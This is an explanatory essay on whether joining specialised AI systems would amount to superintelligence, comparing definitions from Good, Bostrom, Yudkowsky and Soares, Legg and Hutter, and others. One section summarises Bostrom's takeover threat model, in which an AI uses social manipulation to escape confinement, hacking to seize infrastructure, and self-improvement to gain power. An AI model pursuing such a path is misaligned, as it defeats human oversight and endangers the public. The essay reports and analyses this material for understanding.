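# Would a system that merges specialised AI capabilities count as artificial superintelligence?

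## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would far exceed humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Machines have outperformed people at single tasks for decades. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, then Go, the Japanese game shogi and predicting protein shapes. One possible route to superintelligence is to join enough of these specialised systems that the whole might outperform people at everything. Whether that would work depends partly on how the systems are joined and partly on what "superintelligence" means, which researchers and forecasters do not agree on.

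### Specialised and general systems

A specialised system performs well in only one domain. A standard example is AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many to check one by one. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chooses moves without doing so. Policy networks suggest moves, value networks estimate how good a position is, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. The networks were trained first on games between human experts and then on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, by four games to one.

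AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein. It works mainly from the protein's sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make up the protein, and the sequences of related proteins. It outputs a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in CASP14, a blind test in 2020 on structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

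Neither program can work on the other's problem. AlphaGo takes in a board position and returns a move, so it cannot take a protein as input. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that AlphaGo cannot even apply what it learned to similar games. Its successor AlphaZero plays chess and shogi as well as Go, but the same paper still classes it as narrow because it learned through millions of games of self-play and not by generalising. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, similarly calls the company's scientific models "highly specialized". He says that AlphaGo found a new strategy for Go, whereas true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go.

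A general system can handle a wide range of tasks, including some that its builders never trained it for. Large language models are the main example today. They are trained largely to predict the next word in a text, which looks as narrow as AlphaGo's training. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this task is special because doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports this argument and contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

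So breadth and strength are separate dimensions. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", puts them in a grid, with rows for performance and columns for "narrow" and "general" systems. AlphaFold and AlphaZero are in the superhuman row of the narrow column. AlphaGo is one row lower, level with the top 1% of skilled adults. The chatbots of 2023 are in the general column, but only at the "emerging" level. ASI is in the superhuman row of the general column. The question is whether joining enough systems from the narrow column would produce one that belongs in the general column.

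The grid's two columns may be too few to answer that question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose objection appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), criticise the grid for treating generality as a yes-or-no property. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. On a scale like theirs, a bundle of four specialist systems could rank above AlphaFold alone and still be far from general.

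As working definitions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches a person across most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive tasks.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean what Agüera y Arcas would call ASI. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

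### Four meanings of "merging"

Proposals to "merge" AI systems can refer to at least four different constructions.

1. Merging weights. Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and engineers can combine the weights of several trained models into one new model without training it again. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, name a shared starting model as the most important condition for this to work.
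2. Mixture of experts. Here the builders train many sub-networks, called experts, inside a single model, and a small gating network picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), typically two to six according to *What Gets Activated* (2026).
3. Routing. A router is a separate component that sends each request to one of several models. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, survey routers that choose among independently trained language models.
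4. Orchestration. An orchestrator is a model that splits a task, hands the pieces to other models or tools, and assembles the results. The one in *ToolOrchestra* (2025) works in a loop of reasoning, calling a tool and reading what comes back, for up to 50 turns.

Merging weights and training a mixture of experts both produce a single network, while routing and orchestration leave the parts unchanged and add a component that sends them tasks. All four can produce a composite system, meaning one built by joining parts with different abilities, but not all of them suit specialists that already exist. AlphaGo and AlphaFold have no common starting model, so averaging their weights is not a serious option. The "experts" in a standard mixture of experts are parts of one model that learn together, and none of them was a working system beforehand. Joining AlphaGo to AlphaFold without changing either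 therefore requires a router or an orchestrator.

### Two example systems

System A contains four specialists, each assumed to be better at its job than any human: a Go player, a protein structure predictor, a theorem prover and a weather forecaster. A fixed switch, which is about the simplest router possible, directs requests by rules that the builders wrote in advance. It sends a board position to the Go player, an amino acid sequence to the structure predictor, and so on. No specialist receives another's results. A request that fits none of the four formats gets an error message.

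System B has the same four specialists, plus a general language model that acts as an orchestrator. The model reads a request in ordinary language, makes its own plan, calls whichever specialists it needs and combines their results into an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes orchestration by the fact that the model itself divides the task into subtasks, rather than following a division that a programmer fixed beforehand.

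B is close to what people already build or intend to build. Musser notes that today's language models can call on other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses. Hassabis says future systems will need almost exactly this design, and gives the example of a model that uses AlphaFold when it needs a protein's structure.

In an invented example, a chemist wants to know which of three enzymes has a pocket large enough to hold a certain molecule, and wants a paragraph on it to send to a colleague. With System A, the chemist has to find the three amino acid sequences and enter them one at a time, and gets back three long lists of atomic coordinates. The chemist still has to compare the pockets and write the paragraph. System B could handle the whole request by calling the structure predictor three times, writing a short program to measure the pockets, and drafting the text. But it might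 measure the pockets wrongly, even if all three structures are excellent, because the result depends on the language model as well as the structure predictor.

Even without its four specialists, B has some generality, because its language model can translate a letter, write code or explain a contract. A's switch can't do any of these tasks on its own. If B turned out to be superintelligent and A did not, that alone wouldn't show that orchestration is a better way of merging than routing, since most of the difference might come from the language model. Measuring what the joining adds requires comparing B with its own language model working alone.

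In some domains, adding a specialised system to a general model may add little. A theorem prover, for example, could be weaker at mathematics than the general model it is merged with. AlphaProof, a specialised system for proving formal mathematical statements, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad together with AlphaGeometry 2. Hassabis reports that an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general model, then performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. AI has since gone well beyond contest problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a question in the mathematics of fluids, among the achievements of current frontier models.

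### Five choices in every definition

The same AI system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several kinds of definition to test a single claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological test batteries or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better read as a demonstration than as a measurement. But the paper convincingly attributes the disagreement to phrases such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which leave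 open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

Definitions of superintelligence have the same gaps. Defining it requires five choices, and whoever applies a definition has to make any that it leaves open.

1. Tasks. Somebody has to say which tasks count. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks but do require the ability to learn new skills. Among the AGI definitions that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects, one covers most economically valuable work and another only scientific research.
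2. Comparison group. These are the people whose performance sets the bar. They might be median adults, the best expert in each field, or a large organisation of experts. "Human level" doesn't settle it, because people differ so much in education and in the tools they can use, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects.
3. Aggregation rule. This is the formula that turns scores in many domains into one score or verdict. It matters most for a system with a jagged profile, meaning very high scores in some domains alongside very low scores in others. Morris and colleagues expect that a system will have to pass a very high percentage of tasks at a given level, though probably not all of them, and decline to name a figure.
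4. Single-system requirement. A definition may or may not include the condition that the abilities belong to one integrated system and not to a loose collection. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Whether four unrelated programs behind a switch deserve the same treatment is another matter.
5. Procedure for the verdict. Someone has to decide that a system has met the definition, on some kind of evidence. Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with this in a contract: under the version of October 2025, an expert panel would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the obvious difficulty, which is how the panel would know.

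Most definitions of ASI exclude System A. Whether System B qualifies depends on how the definition makes these five choices.

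## Which tasks count, and which people the system is compared with

Most definitions of superintelligence name a set of tasks and a group of people the machine must outperform at them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea of artificial superintelligence to a 1951 warning by Alan Turing and a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, but he did not specify which tasks or which people. Good specified both, and later authors have mostly adjusted his choices.

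### From "all intellectual activities" to "almost every" problem

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers every intellectual activity and compares the machine with every individual, so the machine has to far surpass even the best person at each activity. A machine that still lost to one grandmaster at chess would not qualify. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

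Good's definition is too strict if "all" is taken literally. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical machine that far surpasses every human at everything except cooking fine food. The machine doesn't meet Good's definition, but it could still cure cancers or conquer the earth.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) loosened the requirement to being "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Under the word "practically", a system that cooks badly could still qualify. But Bostrom also named three fields that the machine has to cover: scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Unlike Go and protein structure prediction, none of these has a fixed input and output, so it is hard to see what specialised system anyone would build for general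 wisdom. Bostrom kept roughly the same comparison as Good, with the best individual in each field.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, instead requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". "Of interest" excludes tasks that nobody cares about, but people care about different things. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI from the field of international security that counts industrial and military operations, and OpenAI's 2018 charter, which counts economically valuable work. A system could do well at one of these kinds of task and badly at the other.

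The 2014 wording also omits "best". A system that easily beat ordinary adults at nearly everything but lost to specialists at most things would arguably fit the 2014 definition, though not the 1997 one. Bostrom probably did not intend this, since another passage in the same book, which Wilks quotes, compares superintelligences with "the best current human minds". But that passage requires less breadth, covering many very general domains rather than virtually all domains.

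The book gives Deep Fritz, a program that is smart only at chess, as an example of a system that doesn't meet the definition. Bostrom still thought that superhuman ability in one domain could matter, and he kept a restricted term for it, such as "engineering superintelligence" for a system that vastly outperforms the best current minds at engineering. In these terms, System A contains four domain-specific superintelligences, including one for Go and one for protein structure. System A as a whole is not a superintelligence, because Bostrom reserves the unqualified term for superhuman general intelligence.

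Some tasks have a ceiling, which makes "far surpass" impossible. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, so no machine can be much better at it than a careful child. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent* (2016), deals with this by grading performance in each domain separately:

- Optimal: no improvement is possible.
- Strongly superhuman: clearly ahead of every human.
- Weakly superhuman: ahead of every human on most occasions, and ahead of most humans on every occasion.
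- Par-human: roughly level with most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses.
- Subhuman: behind most people.

A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, or optimal where the domain has a ceiling. The grades also distinguish between kinds of victory that the word "superhuman" covers. AlphaGo's four-to-one win over Lee Sedol looked more like weak than strong superhumanity, because Lee won a game.

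Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the definition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares of the same institute. According to SuperSummary's study guide, they call a mind superintelligent if it far outdoes every human "at almost every sort of prediction and steering problem". Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means choosing actions that lead to a desired outcome.

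*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, explains that anything that does the work of prediction and steering counts as intelligent, whatever is inside it. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers a game towards checkmate. Prediction is easier to grade than steering. Paying a forecaster in proportion to the probability they gave to the true outcome would reward overconfidence, because a forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely earns more on average by announcing 100%. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes that incentive. Steering has no common scale, since two equally skilled generals may want opposite things, so a fair contest between System B and a person would have to give them the same goal.

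System A already does both prediction and steering. Its weather forecaster and structure predictor make predictions, its Go player steers a game, and its theorem prover steers towards a proof. But it lacks range. The phrase "almost every sort of problem" also requires range, but it doesn't specify how to count sorts. Go, chess and shogi might be three sorts of steering problem or one.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less settled about the comparison group. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the threshold for ASI at exceeding every human at almost every mental task, but just before that it describes the machines they worry about as smarter than any living person and smarter than humanity collectively. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, separates these two standards because they are so different, and doubts that a machine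 smarter than any single human would be very threatening in itself.

### Levels of performance against range

Under Good's definition and those that followed it, a system either is superintelligent or is not. The grid by Morris and colleagues instead gives each system a position, and it measures specialised and general systems against the same human standard. Its performance levels are listed below, with the examples the paper gave in 2023.

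| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None in 2023 |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | None in 2023 |
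| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None in 2023 (this cell is ASI) |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question. To be "competent" at translating Finnish, a system must match the median of people who can translate Finnish, not of all adults, most of whom would score zero. This makes the level harder to reach than it sounds. The level also depends on who has learned the skill, and for some tasks that specialised systems do, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, hardly anyone tries unaided.

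The grid has a cell for narrow superhuman systems because AlphaFold is better than every person at its task. Anyone classifying AlphaFold on a single scale would have to deny this or call it superintelligent. The grid rates performance and range separately, so they can give AlphaFold the highest performance level without implying anything about its range.

Morris and colleagues define a narrow system as one for a clearly scoped task "or set of tasks", so merging specialists does not by itself move a system out of the narrow column. System A handles a clearly scoped set of four tasks. It would still be narrow with forty specialists behind the switch, and perhaps with four hundred, as long as the builders had listed the tasks beforehand. A system in the general column must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, which no list of finished specialists covers.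 If a user tried to teach System A the rules of a new board game, it would return an error message.

System B belongs in the general column, but how high up depends on its language model. *What is AI superintelligence?*, an October 2024 article from the Australian research centre ADM+S, reports that some researchers thought language models fundamentally incapable of general competence in Morris's sense. That view has become harder to hold. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI achievements in 2026 includes the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. The models behind this work are much more capable than the chatbots in the 2023 grid, though these results don't show that any system is competent at most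 cognitive tasks.

### A score with no threshold

It is also possible to define intelligence without mentioning people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in 2007 with a single number for any agent, meaning anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which is a world together with a rule for handing out rewards. A game of Go against a particular opponent is one example.
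- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each limited to between 0 and 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
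- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The score is the sum, over all environments, of the agent's expected reward multiplied by the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Specialists do badly on this measure. If the shortest program for Go and an opponent were 1,000 bits long (an invented figure), flawless play would add at most 2<sup>−1000</sup> to an agent's score. Three more specialists would add three more tiny amounts. An agent gains far more by doing well in the many simple environments, most of which it has never met, so it has to learn from experience. System A cannot do this. System B can learn at least some patterns from its current exchange, so it would probably score higher, with nearly all of the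 difference coming from its language model.

The formula does not mark a human level. A person and a thermostat would each have a score, and other scores are possible between any two. Somebody has to decide which score counts as "superintelligence", and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one over a nearby one. AIXI, a theoretical agent, achieves the highest possible score by definition, but it is incomputable, so real systems can only approximate it.

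Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with "play Go" as a built-in command, Go would have a very short program and a large weight, so AlphaGo's score would rise sharply. Among reasonable languages, the choice matters less as environments get more complex, but the simplest environments have most of the weight.

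Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, therefore use the score as a guide rather than a test. They argue that AGI and ASI lie on a continuum and need no exact boundaries, as long as the gap between them is large. They add that if "all computable tasks" seems too broad, the set could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest. This restriction brings back Bostrom's phrase and again raises the question of whose interest counts.

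### Setting the bar at a whole research field

For practical purposes, Genewein and colleagues return to comparing systems with humans. They use "AGI" for a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with the "competent" level of the general column. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. To count as ASI, a system has to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each is superhuman in only one domain.

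Good and Bostrom compared the machine with individuals. Genewein and colleagues chose collectives because a single ASI might consist of millions of instances running at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is one AI or many. Comparing it with a large organisation avoids having to decide. They define the collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, including whatever its best member could do alone.

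They also say an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010, and should be about ten times faster. If there were 20,000 experts, the machine would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within about a year.

The date is fixed because people become more capable as their tools improve, which raises the standard for "better than humans". In the extreme case, a group of people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer, so no machine could ever beat them. Experts with 2010 technology and a ten-year limit could not build an ASI, according to the paper. Bostrom's word "current" in "the best current human minds" also fixes a date, but only for the minds and not for their tools.

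Even a specialised system can struggle to meet this bar in its own domain. If the task is to find the structure of one protein, thousands of structural biologists with ten years and 2010 equipment could often do it by experiment. Jumper and colleagues measured AlphaFold against such experimental structures, so System A's structure predictor might win only on speed. The biologists could not do the same for the hundreds of millions of protein sequences now known. The verdict depends on whether "one problem" means one protein or all of them, which the yardstick doesn't specify. The date also doesn't rule out lesser tools, so tens of thousands of experts might well spend the ten years writing a strong Go program, and System A's Go player would then face software instead of people.

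Genewein and colleagues consider and reject an alternative definition, which they call "human obsolescence". On that definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. An advantage is that the definition needs no date, since the humans in the test may use the ASI itself. But they think it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, if people can go on amplifying their abilities with AI far into the superhuman range. They also think it is misleading, because even if humans could add no cognitive work in theory, an ASI would still need them in order to produce results that people find useful and worthwhile.

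They also mention briefly that a system performing at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and never above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. This point matters more for merging, because no person is an expert in cardiology, contract law, Finnish and plasma physics at once. Joining many parts that are each only as good as a human expert could therefore produce a system with a range of expertise no person has ever had. Good's definition would exclude it, since the best cardiologist would still be its equal at cardiology. Whether it counts depends on whether the machine has to beat the best person in each field or only to outdo every single person across all fields together.

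### Rival definitions applied to the same systems

The framework in which Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI is a procedure for judging definitions. It scores each one as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Whether it yields a test whose result competent people would agree on.
2. Whether it requires breadth, with the domains fixed in advance or with transfer to unfamiliar tasks.
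3. Whether it states if the system must act autonomously.
4. Whether it specifies the comparison group or other standard.
5. Whether the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a given verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones does not combine the scores into a total, because that would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

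The claim rests on outperforming a well-educated adult on "many individual cognitive tasks". The table sets out what each kind of definition counts and the result it gave:

| Kind of definition | What it counts | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Output on a chosen set of tasks | Holds, if one accepts the tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human workers | Undecided without evidence on labour |
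| Levels of AGI | Position in the grid | "Emerging", the lowest level |
| Psychometric | A full profile of mental abilities | Fails, mainly on long-term memory |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | Fails: the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on puzzles that people find easy |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects a single definition | Refuses a yes-or-no answer |

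Today's systems might produce different entries, but a definition would still need to specify the tasks as well as the people the system is compared with. The performance and psychometric definitions can both use the well-educated adult, yet they give different results for the same systems. This is because the first requires the machine to beat that adult at many tasks, while the second requires it to match the adult in every broad area of ability.

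System A shows how the performance definition can go badly wrong. It outperforms a well-educated adult at Go, protein structure prediction, theorem proving and weather forecasting. With a few hundred more specialists, it would outperform that adult on "many individual cognitive tasks" by any ordinary reading, but it still could not summarise a letter. Aguilera Briones gives the performance definition a low score for breadth because whoever makes the claim also picks the tasks. The psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions score high, because the first takes its domains from an existing theory of human abilities and the second uses puzzles that the system has not prepared for.

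People who favour the performance definition reasonably reply that a system able to handle most of the work in an educated adult's job shouldn't also need the adult's kind of memory or have to solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this has force, but sees it as an argument about which definition should have authority, and thinks supporters should make that argument openly. To check whether the choice of categories had produced the disagreement, Aguilera Briones regrouped the definitions into those based on output and those based on underlying capacity. The two groups still disagreed, but this is weak support, as Aguilera Briones admits, because one person devised both groupings.

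The framework covers AGI, but its criteria also reveal a weakness in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI, which relies on a hypothetical comparison group. The definition describes this group in unusual detail, down to the year of its technology, but no one will actually assemble 20,000 experts, take away every tool made since 2010 and wait ten years for the result. Two competent judges could therefore easily disagree about how well the experts would have done.

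### Where Systems A and B come out

B's position depends on how good its language model is outside the four specialist domains. The table covers three cases. In the first, the model is as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. In the second, it matches a good expert in every field. In the third, it is far better than the best individual in every field, but no better than an organisation of tens of thousands of experts. In all three, B can learn new skills.

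| Definition | System A | B, median level | B, expert level | B, far above every individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom (1997) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom (2014) | No | No | Depends on which humans | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | No | No | No | Yes, if the bar is any single human |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman, but narrow | Competent AGI | Expert AGI | ASI |
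| Genewein and colleagues | No | AGI | Between AGI and ASI | Not yet ASI |
| Legg and Hutter | Very low score, no verdict | Higher score, no verdict | Higher still, no verdict | Higher still, no verdict |

System A can do too few tasks to count as superintelligent, whichever people it is compared with. Even a ten-year-old child would outperform it at nearly everything outside its four domains. Improving its specialised components would not change this, and adding more would help only if they eventually covered almost everything people do, including tasks that nobody listed beforehand.

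For System B, the comparison group matters more. The definitions differ most on the last version of B, which counts as an ASI under the definitions of Good, Bostrom, and Morris and colleagues, but not under that of Genewein and colleagues.

In most cases B gets the same verdict that its language model would get alone, because its four specialists cover only four domains and the definitions cover virtually all of them. But the specialists could make B qualify if the language model already beat the comparison group in almost every domain and the few exceptions included domains that the specialists cover, such as protein structures or weather.

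## Whether superhuman skill at a few decisive tasks is enough

The breadth criterion requires a superintelligence to surpass people in virtually every cognitive domain. Good, Bostrom, Morris and colleagues, and Genewein and colleagues all include some form of it in their definitions. The key-task criterion requires only superhuman performance on a few decisive tasks, such as AI research, however badly the system does elsewhere. Few people define "superintelligence" this way. People more often use the key-task criterion to judge which systems would change the world, and they can do so while defining superintelligence broadly, as Bostrom does.

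Suppose System A's builders replace its weather forecaster with a specialist that does AI research far better than any laboratory. The system still cannot summarise a letter, so it is about as far from superintelligence as before under the breadth criterion, but it might already qualify under the key-task criterion.

### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six tasks at which an AI could have what he calls a "superpower":

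| Superpower | What the system excels at | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and other ways to raise its own intelligence | Further abilities, including the other five |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, even against clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Human helpers, or release from confinement |
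| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology, such as biotechnology | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people pay for | Money, and the influence it buys |

Bostrom chose these tasks because they would help an AI trying to take control from people. Theorem proving, weather forecasting and Go are not on the list. He also counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so beating the best individual hacker would not be enough.

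Intelligence amplification has a special place on the list, because a system could use it to acquire the rest. The argument has four steps:

1. A system could be far better than people at AI research while being poor at much else.
2. AI research can produce whatever cognitive abilities the system lacks.
3. The system, or whoever runs it, has the computing power and the motive to do that research.
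4. So the system will soon gain the missing abilities, or build a successor that has them.

Genewein and colleagues describe how such a process could accelerate itself. AI that speeds up research makes AI cheaper and more capable, so more and better systems can work on the next round. If the growth rate rises along with ability, growth could be hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. Every doubling takes the same time in exponential growth, whereas in a simple case of hyperbolic growth each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next takes six and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical process can do this, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth long before then, though nobody knows at what point. They also describe a much slower possibility, in which each equal step in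 ability requires several times as much computing as the last.

The second step looks the weakest. Researchers can train a system to do something better only if they can tell whether it is improving. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but the effect of a housing policy may take twenty years to appear, and even an excellent AI researcher would have to wait for it. Simulation or data from similar cases might shorten the wait, so this objection applies more to the word "soon" than to the whole argument.

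Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion applies to a later system. An altered System A that could build a superintelligence within a year would still be unable to summarise a letter today. This difference may hardly matter to someone deciding how to guard against such a system, but it matters a lot to whether merging specialists produces superintelligence, because the missing abilities would come from new research and training, not from joining the original parts.

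### Judging a system by its consequences

Another argument for the key-task criterion, one that makes no prediction about self-improvement, is that people want a threshold for superintelligence mainly because of what such a system could do to the world. Its effects would depend on particular abilities and not on many others, so a threshold based on coverage measures the wrong thing. The hypothetical machine that surpasses everyone at everything except cooking is an easy case, since its weakness at cooking would make nobody feel safer.

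Similar reasoning underlies the benchmark GDPx. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks that choose domains by share of the economy, because AI's impact is so unevenly spread. They think anyone tracking the most advanced models should look where those models will have the most impact. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and their 206 tasks cover eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and AI self-improvement.

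Kan and colleagues' list overlaps with Bostrom's on hacking, technology research and improving AI, but GDPx has no domain for persuasion, and Bostrom's list has no separate entry for law. The lists differ because Bostrom was thinking of an AI taking over, while Kan and colleagues were thinking of where the best models are worth paying for. A key-task definition therefore has to specify what the tasks are decisive for. Otherwise, its supporters can pick the tasks at which their favourite system already does well, which is the weakness Aguilera Briones found in the performance definition of AGI.

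Large consequences also don't require intelligence. An engineered virus could kill millions of people, yet it has no cognitive ability. The consequence argument therefore gives a good reason to watch systems with dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to call them superintelligent.

### How gaps limit a system

Supporters of the breadth criterion can also argue that a system lacking an important skill depends on people whenever its work requires that skill. If an AI could design a drug but not run a clinical trial, its owners would need doctors and regulators, who might work slowly or refuse.

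The tasks an AI can't do limit how much it can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks of human work in sequence, and an AI can instantly do the tasks that fill 90 of them. The remaining tasks still take ten weeks, so the project runs ten times faster, and making the AI better at the tasks it already does would not help. In general, if an AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*). That is 100 times for 99% of the work and 1,000 times for 99.9%. The last few tasks therefore matter more than most of the earlier ones, which is a reason to include "virtually all" in a definition of superintelligence.

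Genewein and colleagues also expect that tasks still requiring people would become economic bottlenecks. They add that this would increase pressure to automate those tasks, so the gaps might not last.

Someone who thinks superhuman skill at a few key tasks is enough could reply that a system with money or persuasive skill can get people to fill its gaps, much as a company director who knows no chemistry hires chemists. This is a good reply to the demand that the system be completely independent, since no human is either. But Genewein and colleagues compare the system with a large organisation of experts, which already has its own chemists, so the reply is weaker against their standard.

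Current models still have gaps in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of overall capability. Epoch is a single employer with a particular kind of work, but its standard is much lower than that of any definition of superintelligence.

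### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Both criteria count abilities that a system already has. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv propose measuring how quickly it can acquire new ones. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long criticised the term AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people fail to notice how much lies outside that range. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is bad at chess compared with a computer. In their view, he seems good only because other people are worse.

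Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to this claim in posts in December 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

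That answer is correct, but it has little bearing on superintelligence as most people define it. Good's definition covers people's intellectual activities, and Genewein and colleagues' covers domains of human activity. Neither implies that those activities make up all possible problems. A machine could far surpass humanity at everything humans do, even if humans can solve only a narrow range of possible problems.

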